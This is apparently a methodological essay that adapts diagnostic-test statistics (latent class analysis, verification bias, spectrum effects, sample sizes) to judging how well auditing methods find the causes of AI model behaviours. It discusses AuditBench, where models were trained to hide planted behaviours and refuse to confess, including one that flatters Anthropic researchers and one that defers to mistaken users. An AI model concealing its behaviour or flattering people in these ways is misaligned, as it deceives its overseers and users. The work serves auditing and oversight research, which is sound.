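A goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the observed combinations of results differ too much from those the model predicts, is therefore a limited safeguard. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) reports simulated studies based on three real examples. At the usual sample sizes, the tests often missed dependence between errors that was large enough to matter. Standard versions were also unreliable when some combinations of results were rare. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates data from the fitted model to see how much misfit chance would produce, helped in those cases. A good fit is thus weak evidence that errors are independent, although a poor fit is a reason to reject the model.

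Data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, show how much the choice of model can matter. A study in Thailand tested 320 adults with fever using a bacterial culture and four blood tests. The original researchers' models allowed the blood tests to share errors among infected patients or among uninfected ones, but not both. Keddie and colleagues added a model that allowed both. Its median specificities for the blood tests differed by 2 to 9 percentage points from those of the model that allowed shared errors only among infected patients. The new model predicted the data best, but only slightly better than the two simpler random-effects models.

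Comparing predicted and observed counts was more informative than looking at the estimates alone. The models that allowed dependence between only two of the blood tests predicted too few patients with five positive results and too few with five negative ones. An audit study could make the same comparison for how often all its methods accept a cause or all reject it.

### How much harm it does

Ignoring dependence does more harm when the shared errors are large relative to the agreement that comes from accuracy. In the example above, the methods were mediocre, so a small number of shared errors made a large difference. If all three methods had a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, with the same error correlation of 0.19 between the first two, the model with the prevalence fixed would estimate a J of 0.93 for those two and 0.87 for the third, all close to the true value of 0.90.

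*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* found in simulations that ignoring dependence usually caused little bias, even when a hidden characteristic had a moderate effect on both tests. Where bias occurred, adding a covariance term worked well. The p53 study cites earlier work in which the independence assumption was reasonable or violating it did little harm. Its researchers had found no sign of correlated errors between laboratories using the same method. A shared mechanism therefore does not always produce shared errors.

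Keddie and colleagues got more mixed results when they simulated studies in which 500 people each had four blood tests, which could share errors, and a culture, whose errors were independent of theirs. When the blood tests shared errors among infected people, a model that assumed independence estimated every test's sensitivity with little bias. But its 95% intervals for the blood tests' sensitivities contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The model also underestimated the culture's specificity, and its 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value less than 15% of the time.

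The culture probably looked less accurate than it was because the blood tests often missed the same infected people. If the culture correctly detected such a person, four negative blood tests made its result look like a false positive. As in the three-method example, the other tests' shared mistakes were counted against the independent test.

Treating the culture as a gold standard was much worse. It lowered the blood tests' estimated specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points, and none of the 95% intervals for specificity contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming independence between imperfect tests is still much better than assuming that one of them is perfect. They recommend modelling dependence among infected people even if researchers are unsure it exists, because doing so reduced precision by at most 2% when the errors were independent.

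Their simulated data came from the same kind of random-effects model that they fitted, with the same degree of dependence for every pair of blood tests. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, tested less regular patterns of dependence. They also criticise the earlier study for inefficiently fitting its most flexible model, which failed to converge properly in 3% to 13% of simulations, and for using a single prior on the strength of dependence without justifying it.

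Cerullo and colleagues simulated five tests under five conditions. A single hidden factor linked the errors in two of the conditions, while in two others the correlations varied too much for one factor to explain. Among diseased people, for example, the correlation was 0.65 between the fourth and fifth tests but 0.15 between the second and fifth. The table gives the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points, for studies of 3,000 people. The ranges cover the results under different priors.

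| True pattern of errors | Probit model | Latent trait model | Independence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.7–5.3 | 3.3–3.8 | 2.9 |
| One factor, sensitivity 55–70% | 5.9–6.8 | 5.6–7.2 | 12.4 |
| One factor, sensitivity 86–92.5% | 3.3–5.0 | 4.3–6.0 | 5.8 |
| Varied, sensitivity 55–70% | 4.2–6.1 | 13.3–13.7 | 9.3 |
| Varied, sensitivity 86–92.5% | 3.5–5.2 | 10.3–14.5 | 5.6 |

The latent trait model did worse than the independence model when the correlations varied, although it was designed to handle dependence. More data increased its error. In the fourth row, the error was 11.1 to 12.4 points with 300 people and over 13 with 3,000, because the model estimated the wrong pattern more precisely from the larger sample. The probit model was the safest choice overall, even for data that the latent trait model had generated, but its results still depended on its priors. Priors that allowed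 only positive correlations produced bias when the errors were independent.

Ignoring dependence between tests did the least harm when the tests were sensitive and the samples small. With 300 people and sensitivities of 86% or more, the independence model did about as well as the best alternatives. Almost every diseased person tested positive on most tests, so correlations between the few misses hardly affected the estimates. Auditing methods are unlikely to benefit from this yet, because the best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of audits, closer to the conditions in which the independence model failed.

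### Judges that repeat their errors

AuditBench's tools all share one agent, one judge and part of the prompt. If researchers treated two of them as separate tests in a latent class analysis, both would probably look more accurate than they are.

Asking the judge several times does not solve the problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight language models judge whether 250 answers agreed with reference answers. The answers came from VerifyBench, a benchmark with human labels, and its harder version. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

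The repeated judgments were strongly correlated even among answers with the same human label. With ρ for this correlation, *N* judgments carry as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. On the 150 answers from the standard version, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. For one of the judges, gpt-oss-20b, ρ was 0.80 under the benchmark's own prompt. Ten of its judgments were worth 1.21, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.24.

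Zhang and Martinez then fitted a latent class model that treated the ten judgments as independent given the truth. It underestimated the judges' total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and version. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the rate measured from the human labels. Under this model, consistent judgments imply an accurate judge, even when the judge wrongly accepts the same answer ten times in a row.

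The proposed alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which each answer has its own probability of being accepted. These probabilities vary around one average for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and ρ describes how much they vary. Researchers need at least five judgments per answer to estimate both ρ and the error rates. With four, two different sets of values can fit the data equally well.

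On the standard version of VerifyBench, 90% of this model's intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the measured rate. But the intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 points for the independence model, so they reflected the uncertainty better but were often not very useful. On the harder version, only 57% of the intervals contained the measured rate. Most of the misses occurred where judges without the reference answer accepted incorrect answers at least as often as correct ones, which violates the assumption that a judge does better than guessing.

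Zhang and Martinez's simulations suggest that the model corrects too little when ρ is high. With a true total error rate of 25% and ten judgments per answer, the average estimate was about 23% at a ρ of 0.50, but 15% at 0.75 and 6% at 0.90. Under the benchmark's own prompt, six of the seven judges had a ρ above 0.7. The simulations used a simpler fitting method than the analysis of the real data, so the results may not carry over exactly. But the problem is unavoidable, because if every judgment repeated the first, no number of repetitions would reveal how often the first was wrong.

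The model describes how one judge repeats its own errors. It does not show whether different judges err on the same answers. Researchers could measure this from the same data, because all seven judges rated the same labelled answers and Zhang and Martinez have published the ratings.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a related problem with statistics borrowed from educational testing. Classical test theory divides the variation in scores into real differences between test-takers and measurement error. One of its statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the questions in a test rank the people who take it. For *K* questions with an average correlation *r* between them, it is approximately

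*K* × *r* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*)

Zhu used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check short science answers against lists of ten required points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. The model was wrong on 4.7% of points, but KR-20, a reliability coefficient, was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523).

The judge's errors tended to occur together. If they had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, so the clustering raised it to 0.522. The choice of answers affected KR-20 even more: in simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 therefore cannot show whether a judge is good enough to score audits. Comparing the judge's verdicts with correct ones was much more informative, because it showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent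 from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present.

Zhu concludes that measuring a judge requires either correct labels or a design that varies the judge's instructions. Unlike repeating one prompt, changing the wording can show whether a verdict depends on it. But if the judge has the same misunderstanding under every wording, its verdicts will still look consistent, so varied prompts do not replace correct labels. Zhu's study did not measure the effect of wording.

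### Reducing and measuring dependence in audits

An audit study can avoid some shared errors by giving each method its own judge and its own investigating model, preferably from a different developer. The judges should still apply the same definition of a correct cause. Each method should use several prompts, because one misleading phrase could otherwise affect every case. If one method searches the training data, another should not rely on the same search results, even if it interprets them differently.

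These choices do not remove dependence caused by hard cases. Researchers can reduce this dependence by analysing easy and hard cases separately, if they can tell which are which. In AuditBench, they would group models by how they learned the behaviour and how strongly they were trained not to confess. Asking an AI judge how hard a case is would probably help less. In Zhang and Martinez's study, the judges' own difficulty ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variation in their verdicts.

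Researchers can measure the remaining dependence with planted behaviours, because they know which causes are true. Suppose two methods each miss 40 of 200 planted causes. If their errors were independent, they would have about 8 misses in common. If they have 14 in common, their covariance among true causes is (14 − 8) / 200, or 0.03. The researchers would repeat the calculation for wrongly accepted false causes. If the covariance is 0.03 there too, subtracting it from the observed 0.0876 in the three-method example leaves 0.0576. With the prevalence known, this gives the true J of 0.6 for all three methods.

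With 200 independent planted causes, the 95% interval for this covariance would run from about 0.004 to 0.056, so the correction would be rough. Researchers could use that range as a prior instead of subtracting a single number. They could also look for the source of the shared errors by running the same two methods once with a shared investigating model and once with different ones. If the covariance is half as large with different models, the shared investigator accounts for about half of it. Researchers could test the effect of a shared judge in the same way.

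The measurement from planted behaviours applies to unplanned ones only if the methods share errors to the same extent on both. Two methods that search the data might both find nearly every planted cause in the invented documents, and so share few misses there, but both fail on an unplanned behaviour.

Retraining for a random sample of the unplanned causes, which can check the hidden class, would also help here. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd's follow-up work found that gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases make accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of dependence. In the three-method example, the most informative causes to add would be those that methods 1 and 2 accept and method 3 rejects. Retraining should confirm about 16 of 20 such causes if the two methods' errors are independent, but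 only seven or eight if they share errors as described.

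## Which cases are studied, and how many

Retraining is the best available check on a candidate cause, but few developers can afford it for every candidate. If developers use the audit's answers to choose which candidates to check, the audit's measured sensitivity and specificity will be wrong even if every check is right. Both measures also depend on which behaviours the study includes and how many.

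### Checking only some of the candidates

In partial verification, some cases never receive the reference test. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of a scan for the spread of oesophageal cancer. Doctors can take a biopsy from a spot that the scan shows, but if the scan shows nothing, they don't know where to put the needle. The patients who have a biopsy therefore differ from those who don't, which causes verification bias.

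Take again a study of 1,000 candidate causes, 200 of them true, and an audit with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose retraining never gives a wrong answer, and the developer retrains for every cause the audit accepted but only a random 10% of those it rejected.

| | All candidates | Candidates the developer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Audit accepts the cause | 240 (160 true, 80 false) | 240 (160 true, 80 false) |
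| Audit rejects the cause | 760 (40 true, 720 false) | 76 (4 true, 72 false) |

If the researchers leave out the unchecked candidates, the audit's sensitivity appears to be 160 / 164, or 97.6%, and its specificity 72 / 152, or 47.4%. The sensitivity is too high because the researchers count all the true causes the audit accepted but only a tenth of those it missed. The specificity is too low because they count all its false alarms but only a tenth of its correct rejections. If the developer checked no rejected causes, any audit that accepted a true cause would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

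Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It relies on the fact that this kind of selection does not distort the audit's predictive values. Two thirds of the accepted causes are true, and 4 of the 76 checked rejections, or 5.3%, are true as well. Because the developer chose those 76 at random, about 5.3% of all 760 rejected causes should be true, which is 40. With *A* for the number of causes the audit accepted, *R* for the number it rejected, and *a* and *r* for the shares of each group that the checks find to be true,

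sensitivity = *A* × *a* / (*A* × *a* + *R* × *r*)

specificity = *R* × (1 − *r*) / [*R* × (1 − *r*) + *A* × (1 − *a*)]

These give 160 / 200, or 80%, and 720 / 800, or 90%.

Correcting for verification bias can reverse a study's conclusion. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical cancer scan with an apparent sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 58% among patients who had a biopsy. After correction, the sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%.

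Begg and Greenes assume that the developer chooses at random which causes to check among those with the same audit result. If the developer instead checks the 76 rejected causes that look most plausible, the sample might contain 12 true causes rather than 4. The correction would then estimate that the audit missed 120 true causes, and the audit's estimated sensitivity would fall to 57%.

De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with their data, because the relevant information is missing. If they recorded everything that influenced the choice, they can use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing label several times with plausible values based on similar cases, analyses each completed data set and combines the results. For an audit, the developer would have to record how plausible each cause seemed before choosing, and drawing the sample at random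 is easier and safer.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, which concerns prostate screening, extends the correction to three tests whose results jointly influence who gets checked. Three auditing methods likewise produce eight combinations of accepting and rejecting a cause, and the developer would need a random sample from each combination, including the causes that all three reject.

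### How few misses can decide the result

A corrected sensitivity can depend on very few cases. In the example, a random sample of 76 rejected causes would usually contain between one and eight of the audit's 40 misses. A sample with one miss would give a corrected sensitivity of 94%, and a sample with eight would give 67%.

Cronin and Vickers found this problem in published research. In a study of 435 women that evaluated a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, only 122 had the reference examination. The corrected sensitivity was 100%, because none of the examined women who had tested negative had the disease. If one of them had, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%. In simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people that verified 10% of them was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

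The developer could estimate sensitivity more precisely with about the same amount of retraining by checking fewer accepted causes and more rejected ones. Checking all 240 accepted causes and 76 rejected ones takes 316 checks, and the choice of sample leaves the sensitivity uncertain by about 15 points either way. Checking a random 30% of both groups takes 300 checks and reduces this uncertainty to about 8 points. The specificity becomes less precise, but its uncertainty is still only 2 or 3 points. Information about an audit's sensitivity comes mostly from the causes it rejects, although developers will naturally want to check the ones it proposes.

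Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, studied 4,185 residents of a German county. Their reference was a laborious test of whether a person's blood could neutralise the coronavirus. They ran it for 430 of the 432 people who were positive on at least one of three antibody tests, and for 426 of the 3,753 who were negative on all three, chosen at random to match the positives in age and sex. In the analysis, each of these 426 people represented about nine of the people who were negative on all three tests.

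### Behaviours that someone noticed

Studies of unplanned behaviours are prone to verification bias because people investigate what they notice. For example, OpenAI found the goblins after complaints about the model's manner, but a slight bias in medical advice could do much more harm without attracting any complaints.

Studies of police officers who assess drivers for drug use have a similar weakness. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises one study that included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired, and whose impairment was obvious in a brief examination. Success with these drivers is weak evidence that the officers would recognise less obvious impairment. In a laboratory study discussed in the same review, officers were less accurate at lower doses for every drug given at more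 than one dose.

Once a behaviour has been noticed, investigators check the causes that someone has proposed. The Begg–Greenes correction can adjust for listed causes that were not checked, because researchers can count and sample them, but not for causes that nobody listed, because their total number is unknown.

Researchers could reduce this problem by pooling the proposals of several auditing methods and human investigators, then checking a random sample of the pool. True causes that only the other methods or investigators proposed would count as misses for each method. If three methods each found 60% of the true causes independently, the pool would contain 94% of them, and each method's sensitivity would appear to be 64%, close to the true 60%. But if there were a third of the true causes that none of the three methods could detect, and each found 90% of the rest, each method's sensitivity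 would still be 60% overall but would appear to be 90%.

Developers could reduce the bias towards conspicuous behaviours by having reviewers list everything odd in a random sample of conversations, then drawing the behaviours for the study at random from that list. The study would still miss behaviours that reviewers can't recognise in a single conversation, such as a small difference in how the model treats two groups of people.

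### A weaker check for rejected causes

A developer might check the rejected causes with an easier method instead of leaving them unchecked. Medical researchers call this differential verification. In a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, patients who could not fully straighten the arm were due to have an X-ray, and the others a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. The researchers combined the results as if both checks were equally good.

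By chance, 181 of the patients with a negative elbow test had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used their results to apply the correction for partial verification, with the X-ray as the only reference. The corrected share of patients with a negative test who had no fracture was lower than the published figure and below the 97% that doctors wanted before relying on the test.

An easier check may also define the condition differently. De Groot and colleagues note that a microscope can reveal slight inflammation in an appendix that would have healed without surgery, so waiting to see whether the patient recovers will identify fewer cases of appendicitis. In an audit, an auditor who retrains the model tests whether removing a cause reduces the behaviour, whereas one who reads the training records judges whether the cause looks likely.

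*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. This is true if the weaker reference misses most cases of the condition. Suppose the developer retrains for the 240 accepted causes but only skims the records for the 760 rejected ones. If skimming finds 12 of the 40 true causes among the rejected ones and raises no false alarms, the audit's sensitivity would appear to be 160 / 172, or 93%.

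But a cheaper check that also accepts false causes can have the opposite effect. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, like the developer's investigation in earlier examples, it would label 100 of the rejected causes true, and the audit's sensitivity would appear to be 160 / 260, or 62%. Researchers should therefore report the results for each kind of check separately, as de Groot and colleagues recommend, and retrain for at least a random sample of the rejected causes.

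### The spectrum effect

Even if researchers check every case perfectly, the result applies only to similar cases, because a test's sensitivity or specificity can vary with the mix of patients. This variation is called the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), when trying to explain why many promising tests had proved worthless in practice.

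*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured the effect for a dipstick test for urinary tract infection. Before seeing any results, doctors estimated how likely each of 366 patients was to have an infection. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients the doctors considered more likely than not to be infected, but only 56% among the other 259. Both groups had the same reference test, a bacterial culture.

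Einhauser and colleagues demonstrated the effect by removing difficult cases from their own data. They excluded the 241 people whose blood had an intermediate ability to neutralise the virus, then recalculated every test's accuracy. They had fixed the limits of this intermediate range in advance and tried only one set.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, everyone | Sensitivity, clear-cut cases only |
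|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

Specificity hardly changed. The gap between the best and worst sensitivities shrank from 12 points to 4, so a study of only clear-cut cases would have made the choice of test seem much less important. Errors in the reference standard may explain some of the difference, since the exclusions removed the people closest to its cut-off, where it is most likely to be wrong.

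*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains the effect by noting that most diseases are a matter of degree and that a test is most likely to misclassify people near the dividing line. In the paper's simulations, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when the trait varied continuously across the population, and 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two separate groups. In both cases, 20% of people had the disease.

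A study that compares models with strong planted behaviours to untouched controls resembles the simulation with two separate groups. Behaviours that nobody planted are more likely to vary continuously in frequency, from most responses to a few per thousand.

### From planted to unplanned behaviours

Whether researchers can apply error rates measured on planted behaviours to unplanned ones depends on how much the spectrum effect matters for audits.

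Accuracy doesn't always vary much in medicine, which is one reason for optimism. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) found a statistically significant association between accuracy and prevalence in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. But the other 15 may have been too small to show one, and accuracy can vary with difficulty even when prevalence stays the same. Leeflang and colleagues suggest that doctors use prevalence as a guide to which studies had patients like their own. This wouldn't work for audits, because the organisers set the prevalence when they decide how many false candidates to list.

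Researchers can also adjust for observable differences between planted and unplanned behaviours. Suppose an audit finds the cause of 80% of conspicuous planted behaviours and 40% of subtle ones. If four fifths of the unplanned behaviours are subtle, the audit's expected sensitivity to unplanned behaviours is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%. Planted behaviours are not always easier to find than unplanned ones. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, whereas a model that picks up a verbal tic by accident has had no such training.

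The main objection to planting behaviours is that it leaves traces that an unplanned behaviour may lack. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Planting left a different trace in their model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent used a tool that made this model write users' messages, the model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data had contained such people. The agent found the behaviour with this tool in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another, but rarely found it with chat alone. The tool would have been much less useful if the behaviour had come from a reward that happened to favour praise.

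Whether a tool helps can depend on the mix of models. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged the results of five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. These tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models that received the stronger training.

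According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, some medical researchers have called a test's accuracy unpredictable because it depends on too many factors. That seems too pessimistic for audits, since developers can plant behaviours that vary one factor at a time. But a single average from planted behaviours is not a reliable estimate for unplanned ones. Researchers should correct a score using the highest and lowest error rates among the groups of planted behaviours, and report the range. They should also compare these rates with results on some unplanned behaviours whose causes retraining has established. If the unplanned results fall outside the range, the planted behaviours lack some important feature of the unplanned ones.

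### How many cases a study needs

Suppose that a study has ten unplanned behaviours with known causes and the audit finds seven. The Wilson interval, which Einhauser and colleagues also used, shows how uncertain this 70% is. With *s* for the observed share, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

[*s* + *z*² / (2*n*) ± *z* × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n* + *z*² / (4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

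For seven successes out of ten, the interval runs from 40% to 89%. Such a study can't distinguish a poor audit from an excellent one. Even ten successes out of ten would give an interval from 72% to 100%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give one of zero width.

Researchers need about 80 true causes to measure a sensitivity of about 70% to within 10 points either way, and about 320 to measure it to within 5 points. If one candidate in five is true, they need 400 cases for the wider margin and 1,600 for the narrower one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 70% and 80%, they would need about 290 true causes for each audit, or fewer if both audits study the same causes.

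These numbers assume independent cases. AuditBench's 896 audits per tool are far from independent, because they cover only 14 behaviours with 64 audits each. If an agent easily recognises a behaviour once, it will probably do so again. The formula for repeated judgments by one AI judge applies here too. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between audits of the same behaviour, 64 audits are equivalent to 64 / (1 + 63 × 0.3), or about 3.2, independent ones, and all 896 are equivalent to about 45. The 95% interval for the best tool's 58.0% would then be about 14 points either way, compared with about 3 if the audits were independent.

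More audits of the same 14 behaviours would measure the tool's success on those behaviours more precisely, but would reveal little about other behaviours. In Sheshadri and colleagues' results, using Petri rather than chat alone raised the agent's successes from 17 to 41 of 64 audits for deferring to mistaken users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 of 64 for concern for animal welfare. A benchmark with only one of these behaviours would have clearly favoured either Petri or chat alone, depending on which behaviour it included.

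Researchers can account for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole behaviours, each with all its audits. They should do the same when a study lists several candidate causes per behaviour, because a behaviour that is hard to explain may lead to errors on all its candidates.

Perhaps only eight of the 14 behaviours provide a fresh test of the tools, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 models that had the other six. The published success rates include those 12 models.

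### Sample sizes for latent class analysis

Latent class analysis needs more cases than a study with a gold standard, because it has to estimate both which causes are true and how accurate the methods are. *Bayesian sample size determination for prevalence and diagnostic test studies* (2004) advises researchers to allow for test errors when planning a study. The minimum number of cases varies between studies, but the model's formulas give an approximate number for a given design.

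The table shows how many cases researchers would need to estimate one method's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. The figures are for three equally accurate methods with independent errors, when one candidate in five is true.

| Sensitivity and specificity of each method | Cases needed with a gold standard | Cases needed with latent class analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 170 | 340 |
| 80% | 310 | 1,430 |

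The lack of a gold standard only doubles the number of cases needed when the methods are accurate, because their agreement leaves little doubt about which causes are true. With less accurate methods, the number more than quadruples. Errors shared between methods would raise it further, because the model would have to estimate them too.

The analysis is also less reliable when true causes are rare. *Latent Class Analysis* concluded from two real data sets and many simulations that the models fit poorly at low prevalence, and that researchers then need gold-standard results for some cases. An audit study should therefore avoid long lists of false candidates.

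At five candidates per behaviour, 1,430 cases would require 286 behaviours. Retraining has confirmed the cause of very few unplanned behaviours; it has done so for AuditBench's invented user messages but not for the goblins. However, latent class analysis doesn't need a confirmed cause for every behaviour. The WeirdChat catalogue alone lists more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, though many of them may be too similar to count as independent. Finding three sufficiently different auditing methods and applying them to all of these behaviours would be harder. Outside researchers usually don't have a model's full training data, so they could neither search it nor retrain the model with a suspected cause removed. For now, a study of this size would need a developer's cooperation.

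## Judging an audit by predictions and interventions

Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated only if we know which candidate causes are true, and for most unplanned behaviours nobody does. Medical researchers with the same problem can evaluate a test in other ways. In construct validation, they check whether the test's results relate to other facts as they would if the test worked. In a test-treatment trial, they check whether patients do better when doctors act on the results. They report their findings as event rates, relative risks or correlations. Rutjes and colleagues expect validation to be gradual, and the field has to decide how much evidence is enough to start using a test.

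Both approaches suit audits of unplanned behaviours, because researchers don't need to know a behaviour's cause to see whether a prediction comes true or the behaviour becomes rarer. But neither result proves that the audit was right about the cause, and a successful fix is especially easy to over-interpret.

### Validating tests for latent tuberculosis

No gold standard exists for detecting latent tuberculosis, in which a person carries the bacterium without being ill. Doctors use either a skin test or a blood test called an interferon-gamma release assay. Both measure the immune system's reaction to proteins associated with the bacterium.

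Tuberculosis spreads from person to person, so people who have been close to a patient should test positive more often. In *Comparison of two interferon gamma release assays*, Adetifa, Lugos and colleagues (2007) graded 194 household contacts of tuberculosis patients in the Gambia by whether they slept in the same room as the patient, the same house or a different house. They then compared the test results with this measure of exposure.

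Such a prediction can fail. *Tuberculin skin test and Interferon-gamma release assay agreement* describes 266 medical and nursing students in Indonesia, of whom 31.9% were positive on the skin test and 16.2% on the blood test. Students who knew of a relative or friend with tuberculosis should have been more likely to test positive, but after adjustment for other factors, their odds of a positive result were 49% lower on the skin test and 82% lower on the blood test.

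The tests may have been inaccurate, but students may also have been unaware of most of their exposure, or chance may have contributed. A failed prediction shows that something in the reasoning is wrong but doesn't identify the error.

Construct validation is more informative when it compares tests on the same people. *Immunosuppression Adversely Affects TST but Not IGRAs* compared blood tests for tuberculosis infection with the skin test in 109 patients with psoriasis and other inflammatory diseases. The blood test results were more closely associated with risk factors for tuberculosis than the skin test results. Skin test results also varied with vaccination and steroid treatment, which can change a person's reaction to the test without changing whether they are infected. The researchers could therefore prefer the blood tests without knowing who was infected.

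The ranking applies only to the purpose the evidence concerns. Trajman, Steffen and Menzies (2013) conclude in *Interferon-Gamma Release Assays versus Tuberculin Skin Testing* that both kinds of test detect latent infection accurately but poorly predict who will become ill.

### Predictions registered in advance

An auditor can make similar predictions about a model, and has an advantage over the tuberculosis researchers because developers can create the conditions needed to test those predictions. Suppose a chatbot ends too many answers with a question. An auditor blames a reward that favoured long conversations, but the chatbot may instead have learned the habit earlier, from customer-service transcripts in its training data.

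| Test | If the reward is the cause | If the transcripts are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use a copy saved before training with the reward | Few closing questions | Many closing questions |
| Ask for poems and proofs | As many as elsewhere | Fewer than elsewhere |
| Say that this is the last message | Still many | Few |

The auditor registers these predictions before anyone runs the tests and specifies what number counts as "few". Other people then run the tests without knowing which explanation predicts which result. Predictions that both explanations make, such as that the habit will continue next month, cannot help decide between them.

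The results change the odds of the proposed cause against its rival as follows:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the proposed cause is right) / P(result if the rival is right)

Suppose each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the reward is the cause and a 20% chance if the transcripts are. Suppose also that the reward explanation has a 20% probability at the start, that one of the two explanations is right, and that the three results are independent under either one. If all three predictions come true, the probability of the reward explanation rises to 96%. If only two do, it rises to 39%, which is too low to count two out of three as a success.

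Someone who believes the rival explanation should help the auditor set the 20% figure, because understating how well the rival predicts the results makes a success look more impressive. The calculation also ignores causes that nobody has listed. For example, a different reward introduced at the same stage could produce all three results.

To compare auditing methods, the organisers could use each one to forecast the outcomes of the same tests as probabilities, then calculate its Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For a 90% forecast, the squared difference is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. An auditor who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The organisers can calculate these scores without a label for the cause.

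Forecasters can still score well because they are familiar with chatbots. To measure what the audit contributes, the organisers could give its report to a randomly chosen group of forecasters and give the rest only examples of the behaviour. If both groups forecast equally well, the report has not helped, even if its explanation is plausible.

### Trials of acting on a result

Even an accurate medical test may not help patients, for example if no good treatment exists. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes the basic test-treatment trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to test A or test B. Patients who test positive get one treatment, and those who test negative get another. The researchers then compare the health of the test A group with that of the test B group.

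*Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* gives the example of the MRC-CUBE trial, which evaluated testing people with indigestion for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and eradicating it in those who tested positive. Such a trial evaluates the test and the treatment together, so if patients did no better, the test might have been wrong, the treatment might have failed, or the bacterium might not have been causing their indigestion.

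According to *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012), randomised trials of diagnostic tests are rare. One obstacle is the number of patients needed, because choosing a different test can help only the patients on whom the two tests disagree. Suppose the tests disagree on 20% of patients, and treatment succeeds in 70% of those patients if doctors follow the better test and 55% if they follow the other. If treatment succeeds in 70% of everyone else, the overall success rates are 70% and 67%. Researchers would need about 7,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could instead give everyone both tests and randomise only the patients with conflicting results, the design examined in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*. They would then need to test about 1,600 patients and randomise 320.

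Developers could run the same kind of trial on two auditing methods. For each behaviour that the methods attribute to different causes, they would choose one method's report at random, remove the cause it identifies, retrain the model, and measure how often the behaviour occurs on new prompts. Where possible, it would be better to retrain the model separately for each report, because they could then compare the methods on the same behaviour.

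Each retraining needs a control. If the developer removes 5,000 suspect examples, the control run should start from the same point and leave out 5,000 unrelated ones, since any change to the data may affect the behaviour a little.

One training run with the cause and one without it are not enough, because identical runs can differ by chance. Suppose the behaviour appears in 12% of responses on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between identical runs. If removing the cause lowered the average to 6%, three runs of each kind would give a difference of 6 points with a 95% interval of about 6.8 points either side, so the developer could not rule out chance. Five runs of each kind would narrow the interval to about 4.4 points either side. That would be good evidence that removing the cause reduced the behaviour, but not that it reduced it by at least half.

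### From a successful fix to a true cause

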